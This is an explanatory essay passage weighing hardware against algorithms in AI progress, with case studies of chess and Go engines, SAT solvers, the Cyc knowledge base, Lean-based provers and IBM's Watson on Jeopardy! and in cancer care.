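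Better programs may depend on better hardware. In the discussion with Zhukov, the chess programmer Christopher Whittington argued that most of Stockfish's improvements were possible only because computers had more speed and memory. Regan notes that developers now set the weights in their evaluations by massive testing. A desktop computer of 1994 might have run Stockfish 8, but programmers could not have used such computers to test it on the same scale. This dependence on hardware supports the inducement version of the claim but also makes dates harder to predict, because the hardware needed to run a program may exist decades before anyone can develop it. Kurzweil's forecast for chess was right because Deep Blue's builders made a machine fast enough to win without waiting for the better program.

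### Go, weather, proteins and oil

Thompson and colleagues applied the same analysis to four other fields. The last column of the table gives the effect they found for a tenfold increase when they compared changes instead of levels.

| Field | Gain per tenfold compute | Variation explained | Data points | Gain, comparing changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 | 93 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 | 209 |
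| Three-day temperature forecasts | 0.33 °F less error | 94% | 22 | 0.21 °F |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 | 7.5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 | 22 |

Weather forecasting is the clearest case of a method that improves with compute. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how each affects its neighbours. Doubling the resolution takes about eight times as much compute. The European forecasting centre reduced the width of its boxes from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 in 2016, which by this rule takes about 13,000 times as much. In the United States, the average error in three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. Better satellites and other instruments must have contributed to this improvement too, but forecasters can check that compute helps by giving a model more time to run than it normally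 gets.

The estimate for oil exploration is much less secure. Thompson and colleagues wanted to study four companies but had usable data only for BP, which uses computers to help map rock from the echoes of sound waves. They found that each tenfold increase in compute raised the share of exploratory offshore wells that struck oil or gas by 43 percentage points. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which implies a total gain of nearly 230 percentage points. The gain can exceed 100 points only because they also estimate that the success rate would otherwise have fallen by 14 points a year as the easy sites ran out, so an error in that estimate would make the estimate for compute wrong too.

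Faster machines were not enough to make chess methods work in Go. A player has about 360 possible opening moves, so even with perfect pruning, each extra ply would multiply the work by about 19. Looking ten plies ahead would take about 100,000 times as much work as in chess, and nobody knew how to program a good way to evaluate positions. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said that a computer might not beat people at Go for a hundred years. A computer did so after nineteen years because programmers changed the method. From 2006 they used Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many possible continuations and concentrates on the most promising ones. AlphaGo then added neural networks that had learned to choose moves and judge positions. These changes in method may be why compute accounts for only about half of the variation in Go ratings.

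The contrast between adding compute and changing the method is even sharper in protein folding. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and researchers test their predictions of these shapes in a regular competition. The trend of 6.7 points per tenfold increase in compute rests on only five programs, two of them versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold. Thompson and colleagues also give results from Rosetta@home, which runs on volunteers' computers. In that project, researchers kept the method fixed and generated more candidate shapes for each protein. In the text, Thompson and colleagues report an improvement of 3 to 8 per cent per tenfold increase in compute, but the underlying figures are 0.003 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one point out of 100.

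For the hardest proteins, a tenfold increase in compute improved the earlier method's score by 0.3 points. At that rate, a gain of 6.7 points would take 22 tenfold increases, far more than any computer could supply. AlphaFold 2 instead used a neural network trained on known protein shapes and the sequences of related proteins, and it reached a median score of about 92 in the 2020 competition. It used a lot of compute, but giving the same compute to the earlier method would not have produced that result. A line drawn through both methods' scores suggests a steady return on compute that neither method necessarily had.

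### What transferred to other games

Deep Blue's speed was useful only for chess, because its 480 special chips were built to generate chess moves and evaluate chess positions. A version a thousand times faster would have played better chess but still been unable to play noughts and crosses. Programmers could reuse alpha-beta pruning in other games, but they had to supply new rules and a new evaluation for each one.

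DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, needed much less human work for each new game. It mastered chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with the same learning method. For each game, it started with only the rules and played against itself, at first almost at random. A neural network learned from these games to suggest promising moves and predict the winner. The program used the network to guide its search, and the search results helped train the network further.

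AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish, and still beat it. DeepMind had used a large amount of compute to train it, with thousands of specialised chips generating the practice games. That training gave the program better judgement, so it needed less search during play. In the test of Stockfish and Lc0 at different speeds, Lc0, a similar open-source engine, was rated above 2200, the level of a human master, with its neural network alone and no looking ahead.

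AlphaZero is better evidence for the method version of the claim than Deep Blue, since one way of using compute produced three different skills. But the three games have exact rules, no hidden information and a clear result, so a computer can play millions of practice games and know who won each one. Most work outside games offers no such practice. The skills also remained separate, because DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for each game. The shogi network began with random moves and learned nothing from the chess network. A human chess player who takes up shogi already knows to protect the king and to look for a move that attacks two pieces at once.

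## Logic solvers and hand-built knowledge: what speed does for symbolic AI

Researchers in symbolic AI hoped that search, which worked well in chess, would also work for logic, planning and everyday reasoning, but progress there was much slower. The machines may have been too slow, the algorithms poor, or the programs lacking in knowledge. Faster hardware alone would have been enough only in the first case.

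### The combinatorial explosion

Suppose a manager has to decide which of 50 workers take the early shift. There are 2^50 combinations, about a million billion. A machine that checks a billion combinations a second would need 13 days to go through them all. For 60 workers, it would need more than 36 years. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion.

If each added variable multiplies the work by b, a machine that is s times faster can handle this many more variables in the same time:

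$$\Delta n = \frac{\log s}{\log b}.$$

A thousandfold speed-up adds about ten variables when b is 2 and about 26 when b is 1.3. Reducing b helps much more than using a faster machine. In the 13 days that the original machine needed for 50 variables with b at 2, it could handle 132 with b at 1.3.

In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill, who claimed no previous acquaintance with AI, blamed the combinatorial explosion for many of the field's disappointments. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, the head of Britain's Science Research Council had asked Lighthill for the survey to help decide which AI research to fund. Lighthill argued that programs that did well on small problems would fail on realistic ones, because the number of combinations grows too fast for any computer. His argument is correct for a program that has to work through most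 of the combinations, but a better program can rule out huge numbers of them at once.

### How satisfiability solvers avoid repeating work

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is a good test of how much progress can come from better programs. A SAT problem consists of true-or-false variables and a list of conditions called clauses. Each clause requires at least one of several statements to hold, as in "Anna works on Monday or Ben does not". The solver must find values that satisfy every clause or prove that none exist. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, because they can express a question such as "can this circuit ever give a wrong output?" as a list of clauses.

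In the early 1990s, the leading solvers of this kind used backtracking. They guessed the value of one variable, worked out what the clauses then required, and guessed another. When they reached a contradiction, they went back and changed the latest guess. Later in the decade, solvers began to learn from their contradictions. Suppose that a weekly rota has three rules:

- If Anna and Ben both work on Monday, Carl must work on Tuesday.
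- If Anna and Ben both work on Monday, Dora must work on Tuesday.
- Carl and Dora cannot both work on Tuesday.

A solver puts Anna on Monday, fills twenty unrelated shifts, puts Ben on Monday and reaches a contradiction. A simple backtracking solver then takes Ben off Monday. Each time it later changes the other shifts, it may try Ben on Monday again and reach the same contradiction, up to about a million times. A clause-learning solver finds the cause of the contradiction and adds a clause that Anna and Ben cannot both work on Monday. From then on, it rules Ben out for Monday as soon as it puts Anna there, whatever the other shifts are.

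Programmers also found better ways to choose which variable to guess next and to undo several guesses at once. Some SAT problems still take exponentially long, but problems from industry usually have regularities that a clause-learning solver can exploit.

### Old solvers on new machines

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared these improvements with twenty years of hardware progress. They ran solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 server, and solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 PC. The test set contained 200 problems from many different sources, and each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory per problem.

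| Solver | Solved on the 1999 PC | Solved on the 2019 server |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers solved an average of 94 problems each on the old PC, while the old solvers averaged 80 on the new server. But each group as a whole solved 124 problems, counting any that at least one of its solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that neither group was a clear winner, with a slight advantage for the new software.

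The old solvers solved an average of 53 problems on the old PC. The new machine alone adds 27 to that average and the new solvers alone add 41, but both together add 138. About half of the total gain therefore appears only when the new solvers run on the new machine. Programmers had probably designed these solvers for such hardware. MapleSat19 won a major competition in 2019 but was the weakest of the new solvers on the old PC, and Fichte and colleagues suspect that tuning for modern hardware was partly responsible.

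The comparison leaves out the biggest improvement in algorithms, because all three old solvers already used clause learning. Fichte and colleagues therefore also tested solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written to represent successive generations of solving techniques. His simple backtracking solver solved 6 of the 200 problems on the PC and 4 on the server, so twenty years of faster hardware did not help it. His clause-learning solver solved 31 on the PC and 98 on the server. Backtracking also benefited from the server when Knuth's preprocessor simplified each problem first, going from 4 problems to 45.

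Fichte and colleagues also used only solvers that run on a single processor, so the results don't show what a modern machine could gain by running many processors at once. They warn that another set of problems might give different results.

### Grötschel's example and the wider record

The most quoted figures on this subject come from linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology's *Designing a Digital Future* (2010) gives an example from the optimisation expert Martin Grötschel. A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. brianpeiris's *Algorithms Rule Performance* quotes the passage under a title that credits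 only the algorithms. But the two factors multiply, so it is fairer to compare them in powers of ten. Processors supplied 3 of the roughly 7.6 powers of ten, or about 40 per cent.

A single planning model cannot represent algorithms in general. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) thinks Grötschel very likely picked the example because it showed large speed-ups. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) make a similar objection to the council's conclusion, which relied on linear programming. They searched 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers for improvements in many kinds of algorithm. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Thompson and Sherry, 2022), a later summary of that work, reports that about half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all, and 14 per cent had improved enormously.

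Grace found that in SAT solving, games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning, gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware. Her evidence on SAT solving shows how much measured progress depends on the choice of problems. Between 2007 and 2011, industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions, held two years apart, took on average 35 per cent less time in the second. The SAT researcher João Marques-Silva collected problems to illustrate the field's rapid progress. One took more than 3,000 seconds to solve in 1994 and a hundredth of a second in 2001, but none of the solvers he listed could solve another.

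These results count against the strict version of the claim, because old symbolic programs gained much less from new machines than new programs did, and sometimes gained nothing. They support the inducement version better, since the new solvers needed the new machines to perform at their best. But people had already written all these problems as clauses or equations. A solver filling a rota may leave workers no time to sleep unless somebody has added a rule against it.

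### The argument for knowledge

The AI researcher Douglas Lenat came to believe that symbolic programs lacked knowledge more than anything else. In the 1970s he had written a program called AM, which started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It rediscovered prime numbers, among other things, but eventually stopped finding anything interesting. Lenat concluded that AM had exhausted what its rules could discover, in which case a faster computer would only have reached that limit sooner.

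*On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, a 1987 paper by Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, argues that programs perform complex tasks well mainly because they have knowledge specific to those tasks. Its best example is Dendral, a program that Feigenbaum and others began in the 1960s to work out the structure of molecules. For one compound, the limits of three-dimensional space allowed 42,867,912 structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form reduced the number to 14,715,814. Rules about mass spectrometry and general chemistry reduced it to about a million, and rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance measurements left only one.

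A blind search could get the same 43-million-fold speed-up from a machine with 43 million processors, which Lenat and Feigenbaum thought might be possible by 1995. But they pointed out that even in 1965 programmers could have asked chemists how they solve such problems and written down the answers. The example slightly overstates the value of knowledge, because some of the reduction came from extra measurements of the compound. Still, the hardware of the time could not have provided a speed-up on that scale.

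Lenat and Feigenbaum also claimed that researchers already understood deduction, analogy and other kinds of reasoning well enough, so knowledge was now the bottleneck. They thought 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competent performance on many narrow tasks. The resulting programs, called expert systems, failed badly outside their specialities. In one of their examples, a skin disease program might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. Human experts fall back on common sense in unfamiliar situations, so Lenat set out to write common sense down.

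### How Cyc's staff wrote down common sense

Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984. His staff entered facts and rules by hand in a formal logical language. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives examples along these lines:

- Nobody can eat while asleep.
- Other people's noses are normally visible, but their hearts are not.
- Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

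People rarely state such facts because everyone already knows them. By 1995, after 100 person-years of work, the staff had written about a million of these statements, using around 100,000 basic concepts. At 220 working days a year, that is about 45 statements per person per day, or roughly ten minutes for each.

Faster computers did little to shorten those ten minutes, because most of the work was deciding what to write. A surgeon can see a patient's heart, for example, so the rule about noses and hearts is not true in an operating theatre. The staff had to record the situations in which each rule applied and express the rule in terms that worked with everything already in the system. Lenat's team originally gave every rule a numerical certainty, but this became unmanageable when dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. They replaced most of the numbers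 with statements that one rule was more likely to hold than another.

Cyc eventually held about 30 million statements, after about 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million in spending. That is 15,000 statements per person-year, compared with 10,000 in 1995. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, but output per person seems to have risen by about half while computers became thousands of times faster.

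Estimates of how much knowledge was needed also kept growing. In *CYC-O*, a 1990s interview, WIRED asked Lenat why his estimate of the number of rules had risen from one million to two million and then to four million. "We drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are," he replied. He expected to add another 20 to 40 million pieces of common knowledge over the following decade. If the total needed is unknown, even a steady rate of writing can't be used to predict when the work will be finished.

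### How Cyc kept its reasoning manageable

Adding knowledge can make search easier or harder. Dendral's rules eliminated possible answers, but each fact in a general knowledge base also gives the program another possible step in an argument. If ten rules apply at every step, there are ten billion possible chains of ten steps. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) recalls that at first Lenat seemed to regard the search for correct inferences as the main problem.

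Cyc's developers limited this search in several ways. They divided the store into contexts, such as a wedding or a business meeting, so the program could focus on relevant rules. They wrote special reasoning methods that take shortcuts on common kinds of question. They also gave up completeness, so Cyc may miss a conclusion that follows from the facts in its store.

One general rule could sometimes replace many specific ones. Cyc's knowledge base included about a thousand occupations, so listing every pair that rarely go together, such as surgeons and masons, would have taken up to half a million rules. The staff instead wrote one rule that two occupations are probably unrelated unless one is a type of the other. This meant less writing, but the program had to work out each case as needed. A faster machine can do that work sooner and follow longer arguments, but it cannot supply missing facts.

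### What Cyc achieved

By 1995 Cyc had several working prototypes. One checked databases for entries that violate common sense, such as an employee who joined a company before being born. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a later project with the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital. Doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a pericardial window is an operation on the sac around the heart). The system was supposed to find suitable patients for a study and show the chain of reasoning behind each choice.

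Lenat thought a program needs a good deal of knowledge before it can learn from reading, so he planned for his staff to write the first million statements by hand and for learning to take over from the mid-1990s. He supported this with pairs of sentences such as "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" and "The police arrested the demonstrators because they advocated violence". A reader needs to know something about police and demonstrators to tell who "they" are. He thought statistics about which words occur together could not settle such questions.

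Lenat's defenders can point out that Cyc's answers came with reasons and that its developer, Cycorp, survived for decades on government and commercial work. Shortly before Lenat died in 2023, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that language models could become more trustworthy by learning from Cyc's explicit knowledge and reasoning.

Critics reply that the promised shift to independent learning never came. Cycorp did not test Cyc on public benchmarks, and researchers outside the company found it hard to use. Cycorp's known commercial products did much the same work as ordinary expert systems and database software, so it is hard to tell whether Cyc's millions of common-sense rules gave it any advantage over a smaller system built for the same job.

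Lenat was right that a program needs a great deal of knowledge about the world to understand ordinary language, but wrong that people had to write down the first large part of it. Today's language models routinely work out who "they" refers to in his sentences about the police, and they learned to do so from text. Cheap computing helped make that possible, as Sutton's bitter lesson would suggest. It gave researchers another way to get knowledge into a program, though it didn't make writing rules any faster. Cyc's failure to reach general intelligence doesn't show that explicit rules are useless, since Cyc is only one project.

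### Learned provers and exact checkers

Explicit rules have become more important again in mathematics, where researchers now combine them with neural networks. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. In a learned prover, a language model generates a step or a whole proof, and Lean either accepts it or reports an error, in which case the prover can try something else. Developers train the model further on the accepted proofs.

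DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a model of this kind with a search similar to AlphaZero's. It trained on millions of problems that another model had translated into Lean. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest. People had to translate the competition problems into Lean first, and it took up to three days to solve some of them. In 2025 two other systems, Harmonic's Aristotle and ByteDance's Seed-Prover, each produced machine-checked proofs for five of that year's six problems.

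Results from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in April 2025, give a rough idea of how much learning and search each contribute. On miniF2F, a set of 244 problems mostly from school mathematics competitions, the model solved 82.4 per cent with 32 attempts at each problem and 88.9 per cent with 8,192. Search here means making more attempts, and 256 times as many added only 6.5 percentage points. The previous version had reached 63.5 per cent even with a very extensive search, so most of the improvement came from better training and a larger model, which had about a hundred times as many parameters.

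Both search and learning depend on exact checking here. Without a checker, a mathematician would have to read up to 8,192 attempts to find a correct one, and developers would risk training the model on convincing mistakes. A faster computer running Lean alone would check proofs sooner, but somebody would still have to supply them.

Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement captures the question people meant to ask. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle produced a Lean-checked proof for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. His original wording was faulty, so mathematicians had to work out what he had intended. Outside mathematics and programming, exact checking is often impossible. Lean can verify that a conclusion follows from the rule about noses and hearts, but someone has to look at people to find out whether the rule is true.

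## IBM's Watson: what thousands of processor cores did and did not do

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful contestants in the history of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The final scores were $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter (Goertzel 2011, *Watson*). Watson ran on 2,880 processor cores. IBM's researchers kept detailed records of what each change to the system achieved, so it is possible to check how much the hardware contributed to the win.

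On *Jeopardy!*, the host reads out clues on almost any subject, and the first contestant to press a buzzer may answer. Contestants win the value of the clue if they are right and lose it if they are wrong, so they need to judge how sure they are before they press, in about three seconds. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) analysed nearly 2,000 past games and found that winners typically answered 40 to 50 per cent of the clues and got 85 to 95 per cent of those right. IBM already had a question-answering program, PIQUANT, which four people had spent six years developing. After a month of adaptation to *Jeopardy!*, it got 13 per cent of the clues right.

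### One clue, step by step

Watson's software, DeepQA, combined more than 100 techniques. Before the match, IBM loaded it with encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, along with related passages that it had collected automatically from the web. Watson had no internet connection during play. One of the clues that Ferrucci and colleagues use as an example is "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", and the answer is Nixon. The system worked on a clue like this in six steps:

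1. **Question analysis.** Several programs parse the clue's grammar. They identify the word that the answer should replace, here "He", and look for hints about the type of answer and for relations, such as one person pardoning another.
2. **Candidate generation.** Search engines find documents and passages related to the clue, and other programs extract several hundred possible answers from them. For about 85 per cent of clues, the right answer was among the top 250 candidates. If it was missing, no later step could recover it.
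3. **Filtering.** Quick tests, such as whether a candidate is the right type of thing, reduce the list to about 100.
4. **Evidence scoring.** The system searches again for each remaining candidate, adding its name to the words of the clue. About 50 scoring programs then judge how well the passages support it.
5. **Merging.** The system combines candidates that mean the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe".
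6. **Ranking and confidence.** A learned model combines all the scores and estimates the probability that each candidate is right. Watson presses the buzzer if the best one is likely enough, given the state of the game.

Suppose the search finds the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." One scorer counts the words the clue and the sentence share, giving more weight to rare words. Another measures the longest stretches of similar text, such as the date. Both give Ford almost the same score as Nixon, because the two names are in the same sentence. A third scorer converts the clue and the sentence into diagrams of who did what to whom, and finds that Nixon received the pardon.

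The learned model determines how much each scorer counts. In a simplified example, Nixon and Ford both score 0.9 for shared words, but Nixon scores 0.8 for the diagram and Ford 0.2. If the weights are 1 for words and 3 for the diagram, Nixon wins clearly, 3.3 to 1.5. With the weights reversed, Nixon wins by only 3.5 to 2.9, so the system's confidence in him would be much lower. IBM set the weights by running the system on thousands of old clues with known answers.

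Other scorers used dates and geography. One clue described a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594. The two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and a date check ruled out Thoreau because he was born in 1817. Another clue asked which country shares Chile's longest land border. Plain text search favoured Bolivia, because newspapers had often reported its border dispute with Chile, but geographical data and better-matched passages favoured Argentina, the right answer.

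Watson was therefore a mixture of symbolic, statistical and learned parts:

| Kind of method | Examples in Watson |
|---|---|
| Symbolic | Grammar rules, diagrams of who did what to whom, hierarchies of types, reasoning about dates and places |
| Statistical | Text search, counts of shared words, measures of a candidate's popularity |
| Learned | The filter's threshold, the weights on the scores, the confidence estimate, parts of the betting strategy |

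Watson could look up the answer directly in a database for fewer than 2 per cent of clues. To do so, it had to recognise exactly which relation the clue referred to, and the clues were too varied for it to do this often. In a sample of 20,000 clues, Ferrucci and colleagues found 2,500 different words for the type of answer, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the sample. Even a program that reliably recognised the most frequent relations would have helped with at most a quarter of the clues. The same problem would have arisen with a larger store of hand-written facts, such as Cyc's. Watson mainly relied on finding text that people had written for other people and judging how well it fitted the clue.

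### From two hours to three seconds

An early version of Watson took two hours to answer a question on one processor. The work is easy to divide, because one processor can check the evidence for the answer "Nixon" while another checks the evidence for "Ford". When IBM spread the work over about 2,500 cores, most answers took three to five seconds. According to *A Hardware & Software Overview* (Dow, 2011), the machine that played in the televised match had 2,880 cores in 90 servers and 16 terabytes of memory, could perform about 80 trillion operations a second, and would have cost about $3 million. The text it searched took up only about one terabyte, and IBM kept it in memory because disks were too slow.

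The two-hour figure probably exaggerates the gain for a typical question. *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013) reports that a question took 20 to 30 minutes on average on one processor, and that only the slowest took nearly two hours. The team's other records fit the lower figure: an average experiment used 2,000 processor hours and a typical test set had 3,500 questions, or about 34 minutes per question. On these numbers, thousands of cores made a typical answer a few hundred times faster. The comparison is rough because the software and processors changed during the project.

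The extra cores let Watson do the same work sooner but did not improve its answers. Watson needed that speed on *Jeopardy!*, where an answer that takes 20 minutes is worthless. Dow said that most organisations don't need an answer in three seconds and could manage with a smaller machine.

Watson's speed also gave it an advantage on the buzzer. It could press within about eight milliseconds of the signal that opened the buzzers, whereas people need tenths of a second to react to a light. The match scores are therefore a less reliable measure of question answering than they appear. Ferrucci and colleagues had also warned that a few games, in which contestants can bet large sums on single clues, are too small a sample to measure how well a system answers. In 2010, Watson had won 64 per cent of its practice games against former contestants.

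Watson had about four-fifths of the computing power that Moravec estimated in 1998 for the human brain, although Moravec's units are not quite the same as Dow's. It still needed new programs for every new kind of task.

### What made the answers more accurate

IBM measured the share of all clues Watson would get right if it answered every one, and its precision, which is the share it got right among the clues it attempted. Suppose a system can answer 40 out of 100 clues correctly and attempts only the 50 where its confidence is highest. If it is always more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, those 50 include all 40 right answers, and its precision is 80 per cent. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, its precision is about 40 per cent however many clues it attempts.

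At the end of 2008, Watson's precision was about 70 per cent when it answered 70 per cent of the clues. By 2010 it was about 85 per cent, so the share of wrong answers had halved. Ferrucci and colleagues credit this gain to continued work on the algorithms. Running the 2008 version on thousands of cores would have given answers in seconds, but about three in ten would still have been wrong.

Hardware and algorithms were partly linked, because every extra candidate answer and every extra scorer took time. The team tuned the number of candidates to balance accuracy against computing cost, so more cores allowed a more thorough program within the time limit. A longer list of candidates helps only if the scorers can pick out the right one. Nobody reported how much accuracy Watson would have lost on a smaller machine with the same deadline.

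Brown and colleagues tested how much the scorers mattered by removing parts of the finished system, a procedure called ablation. They used 3,508 clues that the developers had never seen:

| Version of Watson | Result |
|---|---|
| Complete system with 50 evidence scorers | 71.1% right |
| No evidence scorers | 50.0% right |
| Any one scorer removed | Less than 1 point lost |
| All 16 scorers that check the type of answer removed | Nearly 5 points lost |
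| Simple ranking method in place of the learned one | 4.4 points lost |

The 50 scorers together added 21.1 points, an average of about 0.4 each. A test of this size cannot detect differences smaller than about half a point, so the small effect of removing one scorer is not surprising. The scorers also overlapped. Several often caught the same mistake, so removing one from the full system made little difference. The best of the 16 type-checking scorers was worth 3 points on its own, and many scorers added between 2 and 5 points to a much simpler version of Watson. If such gains added up, ten scorers could have supplied all 21 points.

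These results count against the strict version of the claim. Without its evidence scorers, Watson would get half the clues wrong however fast the machine. Its accuracy rose to 71 per cent because people wrote dozens of programs, most of which helped a little.

### Eleven million processor hours

Computing power improved Watson's accuracy mainly by letting the team run experiments. In three years the researchers ran more than 5,500, averaging about 2,000 processor hours each. That is about 11 million hours in all, or 1,250 years on a single processor. By the end of the project, they had run more than 7,000 experiments. Brown and colleagues describe a separate cluster of several hundred servers that could test a new version on several thousand clues in a few hours.

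The team needed so much computing to run large tests, because most improvements were small. If a new scorer adds half a point, a test on 100 clues will probably miss it, and the researchers may discard a useful idea or keep a useless one. Large tests also helped them decide which problems to leave alone. The answer to one clue was the woman in *Ivanhoe* whose love led to the knight's disinheritance. The clue contained both "his" and "her", and Watson failed to identify which word referred to the answer. The researchers checked and found that such clues were extremely rare, although the problem had looked common, so they did no more work on it.

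Ferrucci and colleagues say that without this computing power they could not have run the experiments and would probably not have thought of many of them. This is good evidence for the inducement version of the claim, since abundant compute helped researchers find programs they might otherwise have missed. But it does not show that hardware determined when Watson succeeded. The team first spent many months trying to adapt PIQUANT and combine algorithms from published papers, with little success. Progress became steady only after late 2007, when the researchers adopted a new design that let them add and test components quickly. By 2010 progress was slowing, because the remaining errors were either very hard to fix or specific to a few clues. With the same design, more experiments would presumably have brought ever smaller gains.

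### Questions from outside the quiz show

IBM also tried Watson's software on questions from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations that researchers had long used to compare question-answering systems. TREC questions have a much simpler form than *Jeopardy!* clues. PIQUANT and OpenEphyra, an open-source system developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, had both been built for TREC questions, but each answered fewer than half correctly.

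| Year | DeepQA before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | About 35% | More than 60% |
| 2010 | 51% | 67% |

The 2008 adaptation took a few weeks. The researchers added components from the two older systems and retrained the final ranking on TREC questions. In 2010 they used what an earlier ranking model had learned from *Jeopardy!* in the new one.

The results show some generality. Between 2008 and 2010, the unadapted system improved by about 16 points on TREC questions while its developers worked mainly on *Jeopardy!*. The adapted system also did better on TREC than the programs built for that test. But Watson at first did worse on questions that were easier to parse, and people had to add components and training data to fix this. The questions in both tests also have short factual answers that somebody has already written down, so success on TREC did not guarantee success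 on questions without such answers.

### Watson in medicine

Medicine was a harder test, because a doctor choosing a treatment can rarely find the answer for a particular patient in a document. In October 2013, IBM and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced the Oncology Expert Advisor, a Watson system for cancer doctors. According to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017), it was meant to analyse the records of patients with lung cancer and leukaemia, advise on their care and match them with clinical trials. MD Anderson put the project on hold in late 2016. Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* reports that a University of Texas audit found the project had cost more than $62.1 million. According to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures*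 (2017), the auditors also found that the hospital had not followed the university's purchasing rules. They reviewed procurement, so their findings are poor evidence of how well the software worked.

The project's leader, Lynda Chin, described two technical problems that faster processors would not have solved. Her account appeared in a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, which Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Every doctor writes differently, and medical records are full of abbreviations and mistakes. Chin found that getting Watson to make sense of them was much harder than people had expected. She also wanted Watson to find groups of patients who respond differently to a treatment, but even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few, and hospitals had no good way to pool their data.

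IBM developed a separate product, Watson for Oncology, with doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The system searched the medical literature for relevant studies, but its recommendations came from the doctors who trained it. STAT's reporters watched three of them discuss bladder cancer with five IBM engineers. The doctors had little evidence on how to treat patients whose cancer had survived six rounds of chemotherapy, but they still had to decide which treatments Watson should recommend. They later added real patients' records, but from these Watson learned what the hospital's doctors preferred, not which patients lived longer. After nearly six years, the system covered seven types of cancer.

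Most studies of Watson for Oncology measured how often it agreed with local doctors. In an unpublished Danish study they agreed about 33 per cent of the time, and the hospital decided not to buy the system. Elsewhere, agreement was as high as 96 per cent for some cancers. These rates are weak evidence of quality. Doctors in different countries treat the same cancer differently, so the Danish result may only reflect differences between Danish and New York practice. Where agreement was high, Watson was recommending what doctors would have done anyway. When STAT published its investigation, nobody had completed a study of whether patients did better with the system.

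In 2018 STAT obtained internal IBM documents that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) says the documents attributed the errors to training on a few hypothetical cases and the opinions of a few specialists. Fortune (2018) adds that no patients were harmed and that IBM called the report "not an accurate or timely representation".

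IBM defended Watson by saying that its advice rested on data from real patients. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) gives the company's figures of 13 cancers covered and 230 hospitals using the system. Some doctors in India and Southeast Asia had told STAT that Watson saved them time. Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, argued that doctors accept many practices without a randomised trial, and compared Watson to a parachute, whose value is obvious. The comparison is weak, because almost everyone who jumps without a parachute dies, whereas patients without Watson still have a doctor who can recommend chemotherapy.

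IBM spent about $4 billion on its health data business and sold it in 2022 to the investment firm Francisco Partners for about $1 billion. The sale alone doesn't prove that the technology was bad, since a business can also fail because of its prices, its marketing or its customers' habits. The training sessions are better evidence about compute. Watson for Oncology was limited by the work of deciding what to recommend and keeping those recommendations up to date, and a faster machine could only have delivered the same recommendations sooner.

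### Kurzweil and the critics

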